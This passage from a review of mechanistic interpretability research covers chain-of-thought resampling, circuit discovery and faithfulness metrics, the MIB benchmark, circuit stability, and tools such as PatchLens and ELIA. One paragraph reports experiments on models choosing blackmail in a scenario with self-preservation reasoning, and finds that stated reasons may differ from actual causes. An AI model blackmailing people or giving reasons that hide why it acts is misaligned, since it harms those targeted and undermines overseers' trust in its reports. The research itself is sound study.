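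The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so resampling every sentence would take about 290,000 continuations, or some 600 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of importance inside the model. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus their attention on a few earlier sentences. These sentences tend to matter more, but the correlation with resampling was only 0.22. Blocking all attention to a sentence and measuring the effect on later ones gave a similar correlation with resampling (0.20). They consider this substantial, given the noise and the fact that the methods measure partly different things, but it's too weak for either method to replace resampling. Rosser and colleagues looked for receiver heads in a smaller model and found different ones at different text lengths.

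Another complication is that a model often repeats an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer came back, using 20 blackmail responses from each of four models, the largest being DeepSeek R1. Statements about self-preservation took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. So the reason a model gives for an action may have little to do with why the model took it.

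They also found that sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere changed the outcome much less than sentences the model itself produced at that point. If a model tends to ignore text it would not have written, an experiment with handwritten edits will underestimate how much the model's reasoning affects the outcome.

Another of their experiments resembles activation patching but moves text instead of activations. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model 40 multiple-choice questions with hints towards wrong answers and selected solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of each solution into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices throughout the solution.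 For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

#### Patching across steps

Resampling identifies sentences but not the components that produce or use them. Dura and colleagues looked for those components in Qwen2.5 0.5B using 32 word problems. They ran each problem once with written reasoning and once without. They then took an attention head's output at one token of the reasoning and inserted it into the run without reasoning, just after "The answer is". No single head made much difference. Patching a selected group of heads together moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning, whereas patching in random activations did not.

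When the model wrote out its reasoning, disabling the best group of heads reduced its accuracy from 66% to zero, while disabling random heads reduced it to 38%. However, disabling a group that the researchers selected by its response to random activations reduced accuracy to 12.5%, or four of 32 problems. Disabling heads also made the model confuse the worked example with the question or leave out the phrase that introduces the answer. The heads clearly matter for producing an answer, but these results are weak evidence that they form a circuit for reasoning.

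In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) got clearer results from a more restricted task. They generated logic puzzles made of facts and rules, with 500 puzzles for each number of worked examples in the prompt. They then had five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters solve the puzzles in a fixed notation. The models were confident about most tokens and were uncertain mainly when deciding which fact to use, whether to add another fact, or which rule to apply.

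For each decision, the researchers changed a fact or rule so that a different token became correct but the prompt stayed the same length. They then supplied the correct reasoning up to that token, so the model didn't have to sample anything. This let them study a step in the middle of the reasoning with ordinary patching.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 30 of the 1,024 heads restored nearly all of the logit difference when the model chose a fact or a rule. Across the five models, the same share of heads restored about 60–85% of the difference when the model decided whether to add another fact. The results were similar when the models wrote their reasoning in more natural language. Disabling the main heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of heads, reduced the accuracy of reasoning steps to nearly zero, although the models could still write in the right format. MMLU scores also fell, but less. The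 heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were harder to isolate, perhaps because several heads read the same information.

These are the best circuit results for written reasoning among the studies described here, but Nguyen and colleagues left out MLPs, and setting heads to zero can itself damage the model. Their method also requires knowing the correct next step in advance, but in free reasoning like that studied by Bogdan and colleagues, a model can take many routes to the answer.

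### Planning a rhyme

Poetry is a convenient test of planning because the rhyme sets a target several words ahead. When Anthropic's researchers studied a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", they found features for candidate rhymes at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to write that line word by word without much forethought. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out, however, that they found such features in only about half of the poems they studied.

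*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between states that control the rhyme and states that only let a classifier predict it. The test for control is to replace a state with one from a poem with a different rhyme and see whether the new line follows that rhyme. Planning can be forward, determining the rhyme word itself, or backward, shaping the words before it so that the line makes sense.

Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, measure forward and backward planning by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. They generate 1,000 couplets per condition and count how many switch to the rhyme they steered toward. For backward planning, they remove the last word of each line and let the model fill it in again. If the steered line had been leading up to "trick", the model should restore "trick" more often than it does in lines from other contexts. They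 report that steering can change the rhyme in many models.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, but there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

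The results that cast the most doubt on rhyme planning come from *Planning or Improvisation?*, which used open models and published cross-layer transcoders. In seven test settings, with 444 pairs and 8,640 generated lines, interventions at the line break did not control the rhyme. They could almost always determine the next word, but the effect disappeared before the end of the line. The models may choose a rhyme only when they reach it, or they may store a plan in a form that these transcoder features don't capture. The second explanation could also account for why steering towards a whole family of rhymes worked for Maar and colleagues. Model size could matter too, since *Planning or Improvisation?* estimates that its models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Haiku.

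### Tasks without a circuit-level account

When studying rhymes, researchers know which word to look for. Summaries, advice and long explanations have no such word, and none of the studies above identifies a set of components that produces such text. Macar and colleagues came closest to judging free text on its merits, but they changed sentences rather than components.

A circuit for a long text would also have to be extremely accurate. If it chose the same token as the full model 99% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 500-token answer exactly with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Exact agreement is too strict a requirement because many different texts would be just as good. However, any looser requirement needs a judge and thousands of samples.

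Free-form mathematical reasoning also lacks a convincing account, because nobody has connected the sentences that matter to the heads and MLPs that produce them. Nor is there a convincing account of how models work on whole code repositories, act as agents over many steps, or draw a conclusion from evidence scattered through a long document. The long-context studies trace how a model retrieves one planted fact, which is much simpler than combining scattered evidence.

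## Checking circuits found in large models

Even when a task has a single right token, a circuit is only a hypothesis about how the model finds it. Researchers test the hypothesis by disabling parts of the model and checking for three properties:

- Faithfulness: the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour with everything outside it disabled.
- Completeness: little of the behaviour remains with the circuit itself disabled.
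- Minimality: the circuit has no parts that it could do without.

Write $m(C)$ for the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ working, $m(\bar C)$ for its value with everything except $C$ working, $m(M)$ for the full model's value, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the value with every component disabled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the definitions

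$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal values are 1 and 0, so a low completeness score is good despite the name. Circuits of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B came close to both values. Each circuit was tested on 40 sentence pairs that hadn't been used to find it.

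Both ratios become unreliable when the denominator is small. If disabling everything changes the logit difference by only 0.1, a circuit that misses the model's value by 0.3 gets a faithfulness score that is off by 3. *Query Circuits* reports that faithfulness is unstable in single-prompt analysis of MMLU questions. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the worst scores on individual prompts tend to occur where the model's own behaviour is weak. They attribute these scores to the metric rather than to bad circuits.

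### Three ways to disable a component

The score also depends on what replaces a disabled component's output. In an invented example, head A copies the right name and another head, G, sets how strongly it does so. On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", G outputs 2, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 2. On another prompt, where the answer is "John", G outputs 3 and the difference is −3. Over many prompts, G's output averages 1.5 and A's contribution averages zero. Someone proposes a circuit that contains A but not G:

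| Replacement for disabled outputs | G | Difference with only A working | Difference with both disabled | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Average over many prompts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |
| Value from the other prompt | 3 | 3 | −3 | 6/5 = 1.2 |

The same circuit seems to do nothing, most of the work, or more than the whole model.

Zero is the hardest replacement value to defend because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, it isn't inherently neutral for a model. The paper also describes optimal ablation, which uses whatever constant harms the model's performance least. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested how such choices affect the faithfulness score of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The score was lower with values from other prompts than with averages, and it changed again when the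 researchers disabled connections instead of whole heads. It also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also report how they disabled the rest of the model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompts, replacement values and scoring so that circuit discovery methods can be compared on equal terms. The benchmark covers four language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC test. It includes only pairs of model and task where the model does the task well. Disabled parts of a model take their values from a matched prompt.

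Each method submits circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far they are from the model's own behaviour, so 0 is best. Some CMD scores were:

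| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, ARC Easy | Llama, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
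| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average across both scores. In Llama, its advantage over plain edge attribution patching is mostly in CPR, and its CMD scores are no better overall. However, CPR also rewards circuits for favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which is odd for a measure of how well a circuit explains the model. Averaged over circuit sizes, EAP-IG's circuits for indirect objects favoured the right name about twice as strongly as the full model in Llama (CPR 2.08) and about three times as strongly in Gemma (3.20).

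Both scores also give little information about small circuits, because circuits with less than 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the scale. A method gets 0.75 if its circuits achieve nothing until they contain half the edges and then improve steadily to 1. Random edges get roughly the same score.

Exact patching of edges did well on GPT-2 small (0.02) but badly on Qwen (0.49). The researchers could run it on only a few prompts. It also measures the effect of each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of disabling many edges together.

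#### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on the benchmark. One team reran EAP-IG on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This matched or slightly improved on EAP-IG in most settings, but on multiple choice in Llama the CMD rose from 0.14 to 0.45. Another team averaged several methods and cut the CMD for multiple choice in Qwen from 0.08 to 0.04, but it submitted results only for the two smallest models.

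In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that relevance patching was the best attribution method on the benchmark, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduced a method that scores about as well as EAP-IG. The newest work, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026), changes both the search and the tests. It trains a program to find sets of heads that matter when patched together. During the search, the program can hold some later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gives the backup name movers a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14), and holding later heads fixed reverses the order (0.60 against 1.16).

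They also disable the circuit and measure the share of the behaviour that disappears. This "kill" score equals one minus completeness as defined above. Their "net" score subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill score. If disabling a circuit removes 90% of the target behaviour and 60% of the others on average, the net score is 0.3, and the circuit probably consists largely of general-purpose heads. On the benchmark's public test set, one run of their method did better on kill, net and CMD than the published circuits from Matryoshka attribution, another 2026 method.

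The largest model in the benchmark is Llama 3.1 8B, about a ninth the size of Chinchilla and a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The scores cover only short answers with matched prompts. The scores don't establish whether the same methods would find faithful circuits, or keep the same ranking, in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### The same model, different circuits

A good score for one circuit doesn't mean that a second search would find the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated searches with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. They also counted how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

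| Change between searches | Average overlap | Different answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New set of prompts for the same task | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.56 share 72 edges. The last row leaves out subject–verb agreement, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows. Overlap was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a bad sign for larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

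Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On the task of predicting a later year, one configuration of EAP-IG gave a 28-edge circuit in Llama and another gave a 10-edge circuit. The two circuits shared only three edges, yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of prompts. On the indirect-object task, all the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. The differences among these circuits are less troubling, because none of them matched the model well.

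Errors in gradient estimates explain only part of the variation. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the average. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting the overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

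Wu and colleagues can reduce part of this variation. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation $a$. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x^k}$$

Here $x^k$ is the blended prompt at step $k$. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But CEAP can't remove differences that come from the model itself. Finding a separate circuit for each subject–verb sentence in GPT-2 small showed that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A circuit averaged over both groups would describe neither, and nobody can test every possible wording.

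#### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy a sequence of tokens. They searched for circuits separately on common and rare tokens and found 75, which differed in structure. But edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

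They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. The same tests found differences in both structure and function in these models.

This is a good response to the claim that unstable circuits are meaningless, at least for a simple copying task. It also means that no single circuit from such a search is *the* circuit for the task. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most repeated searches find. They also warn against testing a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections working, as many studies do, because this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with leaving only the selected edges working.

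### Random networks and stated alternatives

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Activity at many places in the network correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a classifier trained on the activations had some success at separating positive reviews from negative ones. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove the correlations, but the fix is less simple for sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal tests.

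A random network does compute something, so a circuit that reproduces its output isn't wrong in itself, but it is a mistake to describe that circuit as a mechanism for recognising sentiment. According to Méloux and colleagues, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Networks often have redundant routes to the same answer, so more data of the same kind won't identify a single explanation.

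They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions $q$ the explanation should answer, which explanations $e$ are allowed, and how to measure an error $\Delta$. The best explanation has the lowest expected error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\Delta\big(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e\big)\Big]$$

In an ordinary faithfulness test, the allowed explanations are circuits, the questions concern the model's output, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. The researcher should report the remaining error and its uncertainty. If many circuits do about equally well, the researcher should report the whole group instead of picking one.

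Researchers should also compare the result with stated alternatives. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights tests whether the result depends on training. Using a partly trained checkpoint, re-randomizing a single layer or shuffling the labels can test narrower alternatives. Twenty random versions are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, since the lowest possible p-value is then 1/21. Several of these controls take no more compute than a forward pass, so they are practical for large models. Méloux and colleagues don't require these controls for exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

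#### Safeguards already in use

Some circuit studies already take precautions of this kind. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set whose indirect-object sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. They also compare each method with random edges, much as Xu compared selected heads with random groups. On Llama's indirect-object task, the gap between 0.74 for the chosen edges and 0.01 for random ones is far too large to be chance. But this comparison tests only whether the choice of edges matters, not whether the method would find an equally convincing circuit where there is no mechanism for the task.

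A stronger defence is to predict the result of an intervention that could easily have failed. If Llama adds numbers by carrying the one, part of its internal state should record whether there is a carry. Copying only that part from "30+47=", which has no carry, to "17+25=", which has one, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In the benchmark's second track, the best method produced the predicted result in 65% of cases at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On easy science questions, researchers transferred the position of the right option separately from its letter in 84% of cases.

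Because the method trains the directions it swaps to make the predictions come true, researchers have to test those directions on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues caution that a flexible enough mapping can succeed even on these prompts when the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

All this assumes that researchers would at least recognise a better circuit if they had one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption in October 2026. They used ten small models from InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to carry out a task through a specified circuit. They added four circuits that people had worked out by hand, three in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. For each of these 14 reference circuits, they

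1. made other circuits of the same size, either by swapping some of its parts for others or by running four discovery methods with 30 random seeds each;
2. scored every circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence;
3. measured on 100 new prompts how often the circuit gave the full model's answer, or for the later-year task, a valid one;
4. counted the pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

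The discovery methods often recovered the behaviour well. The table gives average results in step 3 for some of the tasks; Edge-SP is a method that learns which edges to keep by training:

| Task | Reference circuit | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Python documentation | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
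| InterpBench task 97 | 100% | 25.8% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| InterpBench task 111 | 97.3% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 99.5% |

But faithfulness was less reliable for choosing between circuits. With values from other prompts as replacements, when two circuits found by the same method for the same pretrained model were compared, the worse circuit scored better in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss from these mistakes was only one or two percentage points. With averages or zeros as replacements, the error rate for some methods exceeded 40%, not much better than choosing at random. Using logit or probability differences instead of the divergence didn't solve the problem.

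Geng and colleagues blame the wrong rankings on the values that replace signals from disabled parts of the model. Components inside a circuit still receive these values, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with artificial inputs. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the correction held on new prompts. The restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute itself, so the experiment identifies a cause of the errors but doesn't provide a better way to score circuits.

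The problem can also affect the search for circuits. Some methods choose edges by their effect on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Beyond Patching* points out that these methods optimise the same quantity that researchers then use to judge the circuit.

Matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one either. On InterpBench task 111, circuits from EAP-IG matched the model more often than the planted circuit did. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test can't establish that a method has recovered the mechanism.

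### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right edges only if they know the model's circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a model that identifies indirect objects through a planted circuit, and measured how well each method ranked the planted edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. Another version, which had the best average faithfulness results, scored 0.71, below plain edge attribution patching (0.73). Exact patching scored 0.28. So the methods that find the most faithful circuits aren't necessarily the best at finding the planted one.

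Such tests can cover explanations too. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 84 partly artificial circuits, with known roles for 163 components. AI agents proposed what each component does and tested their guesses by intervention. They produced useful explanations, though none of the four language models used to power the agents was best throughout. The researchers then tried the agents on an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, where there are no known roles to check the explanations against.

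The main obstacle to checking circuits in large models is that there is no known correct circuit to compare them with. Ordinary training doesn't produce a description of the circuit a model learns, so researchers have to build a known circuit into a model, which is easiest in a small network that does nothing else. In toy networks they can even check every possible circuit, but this is infeasible with billions of parameters. Circuits identified by hand, such as the one for indirect object identification, are only a partial substitute because they are themselves hypotheses and may omit backup heads.

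If a method fails on a planted circuit, researchers need a good explanation for the failure before trusting the method on a large model. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work there, because a small artificial network may lack the redundancy and overlapping roles of a large one. In Geng and colleagues' study, choosing between two circuits by faithfulness gave the worse one in 18% of pairs from pretrained models but only 9% of pairs from artificial ones, although the two groups also involved different tasks.

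Researchers can plant a behaviour in a large model by fine-tuning it, as in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 with natural language autoencoders. The auditors could check their conclusion against what the model had been trained to do. But knowing the trained behaviour would not show whether a proposed circuit was correct, because the fine-tuning did not specify which heads and neurons produce that behaviour.

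## User feedback and the design of analysis tools

Researchers have to propose a circuit before they can test it, and they usually do so after looking at a display of the model's internals. Large models have too many components to inspect individually. Spending ten seconds on the attention pattern of each of the 16,128 heads in Llama 3.1 405B would take about 45 hours for a single prompt. An analysis tool therefore has to leave out most of the model, and users are unlikely to investigate components they never see.

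Early tools mostly left users to decide what to look at. BertViz, which Jesse Vig published in 2019, draws lines from each token to the tokens a head attends to. It can also show every head as a thumbnail in a grid, which is manageable for GPT-2 small's 144 heads but not for thousands. AttentionViz (2023), whose developers interviewed experts about their needs, plots a head's queries and keys from many sentences in one shared space, so users can look for patterns that hold across inputs. The LM Transparency Tool (2024) works backwards from a prediction and shows only the components that mattered for it. This makes the display much smaller, but it hides any component that the scoring method underrates.

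### Reading graphs with circuit-tracer

The circuit-tracer library lets users decide how much of an attribution graph to hide. Hanna and colleagues connected it to the Neuronpedia website, so people can trace some smaller models without writing code. The user enters a prompt and chooses what share of the total influence the remaining nodes and edges should keep, such as 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. Clicking on a feature shows its strongest inputs and outputs and the texts that activate it most. The user can pin important features to a separate panel, group similar ones and label them. The page's web address stores the whole annotated circuit, so users can share it as a link.

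Users can test the labels they give to features by changing the strength of those features. Hanna and colleagues labelled a group of "Texas" features in Gemma 2 2B on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied these features by −4 and set the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This result supports the labels, although changes this large may push the model well outside its normal range.

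Hanna and colleagues present case studies rather than a user study. In November 2025, they wrote that labelling and grouping were still highly manual.

### PatchLens and its users

PatchLens is a browser tool for people without a background in AI research. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed the tool, from a first workshop to a controlled comparison with another tool.

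Thirteen philosophy graduate students took part in the workshop. They used a programming notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, then explored questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student entered a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from this.

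Ten of the 13 students knew little or nothing about heatmaps, the usual way to display logit lens results. Several wanted to intervene on the model to check whether it used the information they saw. The students were also confused that a model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, and discussing this took up much of the session.

Lincroft and colleagues drew on the workshop and earlier research to identify five design challenges:

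- Internal states have no readable form, and the standard charts assume experience that beginners lack.
- An intervention is only one part of an experiment. Users also have to find suitable prompts, interpret the result and decide what to try next.
- A patch that changes nothing can be informative to a researcher, but a beginner can't distinguish it from a bad prompt or a broken tool.
- Each technique supports only limited conclusions, and nothing in its output makes those limits visible.
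- The model behaves differently from the chatbots that people know.

PatchLens displays a grid with one row per token and one column per layer, and each cell shows the top word under the logit lens. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of another's. For example, dragging the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the answer of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from "Rome" to "Paris". A tutorial provides prompts that the developers have tested, with hints on request. Only 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, so users of Llama 3.1 405B have to skip or collapse most of its 126 layers.

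The developers chose the logit lens over fitted alternatives such as the Jacobian lens, which add a step the model doesn't perform. This keeps the tool simple but makes the middle layers, where users may want to patch, harder to read.

#### The pilot

Ten philosophy graduate students from a later year tried the first complete version for two hours. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 100. The mean was 51.9, with individual scores from 32.5 to 75, and a common benchmark for acceptable usability is 68. With nine people, the score is a rough guide at best, and the written comments were more useful:

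| Feedback | Response |
|---|---|
| Users needed outside help to navigate the tool | The developers built in a walkthrough |
| The control for skipping layers was unclear | They added a short explanation beside it |
| The orange fill on the final predicted token was unclear | They removed it |
| Some users forgot how the two techniques differ | They expanded the tutorial and linked explanations from each view |
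| Spaces at the end of a prompt gave misleading output | They made the tool clean up spaces automatically |
| The screen looked crowded | They declined to thin out the grid, because it shows the progression across layers |
| Users wanted to patch several places at once | They declined, to keep the idea of patching simple |

Lincroft and colleagues call the problem with spaces a correctness bug. The fix may also hide a real property of the model from learners, because a space at the end of a prompt can change the model's next token.

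#### The comparison with Transformer Explainer

The researchers then recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to transformer architecture that runs GPT-2 in the browser. Afterwards, both groups answered the same 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
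|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Extended one of the tool's example prompts | 18 people | 14 people |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

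The knowledge result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer to one of 0.34 for PatchLens, which makes a large benefit from PatchLens unlikely. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 questions or more. One question depended on the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't use, and leaving it out reduces the gap from 1.22 to 0.91 questions. Nobody took a test beforehand, so the study can't measure how much either group learned.

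PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, even though they answered fewer questions correctly. Their self-ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine learning objectives, compared with one for the other group. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, but it is a reason to be careful with tools that make a model's internals look easy to read.

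The difference in self-written prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts of their own, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many of the PatchLens prompts reused the form of a tutorial question with new content. For example, the tutorial shows that a model can't remember a favourite colour from an earlier conversation, and one participant tested this with a favourite pet.

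However, PatchLens shows no results until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that users try their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a ready-made example. The study's results don't show how much of the difference comes from these design choices and how much from being able to intervene on the model.

PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability in this study, still below the benchmark. The score was 7.2 points higher than in the pilot, but the two studies had different populations and the pilot had an instructor, so the redesign may not explain the improvement. Some participants again complained about the layout.

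### Usability, understanding and correctness

A usability score shows whether people can operate a tool and are comfortable with it. To find out whether they understand the model, researchers have to give them questions or prediction tasks with known answers. Neither result shows that the tool's analysis is correct, and checking that requires experiments on the model itself. Someone can read a logit lens grid without difficulty and still reach the wrong conclusion because the model relies on information the lens doesn't show.

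#### ELIA: explanations written by a model

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) added machine-written explanations to three kinds of analysis of OLMo 2 7B. Users can see which input tokens influenced the output, which known tasks a prompt resembles in activation space, and which transcoder features were active. Qwen2.5-VL, a 72-billion-parameter model that can read images, describes each chart in ordinary language.

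The same model then splits its explanation into separate claims. A program checks the numerical claims against the data behind the chart, and Qwen helps judge the more abstract ones. In total, 628 of 667 claims passed, with pass rates from 86.8% to 100% depending on the type of explanation. The paper's text describes the scores for circuits as uniformly perfect, but its table shows that 11 of 308 circuit claims failed.

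These figures probably overstate how well the explanations describe the model. In one published example, the checker accepted a claim that early layers encode the basic elements of the text because this is "a well-established general principle". That may be true of language models in general, but it isn't evidence about this prompt. Even when a numerical claim passes, this shows only that the explanation matches the chart.

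The charts need testing too. Eidt and Feldhus found that disabling the features and paths in their circuits changed the output much more than disabling random ones, so the circuits include some that affect the output. But their transcoder has only 512 features per layer, less than a hundredth as many as Draye and colleagues' transcoder for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. A transcoder with so few features probably misses many of the distinctions that the model makes.

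In a user study of ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, intermediate users 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to understanding. However, the study had no group without the machine-written explanations, and the questions may have been easy. With so few participants and scores this close to the maximum, the lack of a significant correlation between experience and score is weak evidence for their conclusion. The usability feedback is more informative. Participants found the heatmaps confusing and the main circuit graph overwhelming, and they often relied on the facilitator for context.

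#### ConceptViz: finding a feature for a concept

Published dictionaries contain so many features that relevant ones are hard to find. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool for the sparse autoencoders of Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. The user enters a concept, and the tool ranks the layers by how well their features' descriptions match it. The user can then browse a map of the features, test one on new text and strengthen it to see how the model's output changes.

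The tool also makes it easier to notice bad descriptions. For each feature, it plots how strongly each text activates it against how similar the text is to the feature's description. In one example, the description mentioned plants, but a text about a factory also activated the feature strongly. The feature was responding to the word "plant" in both senses.

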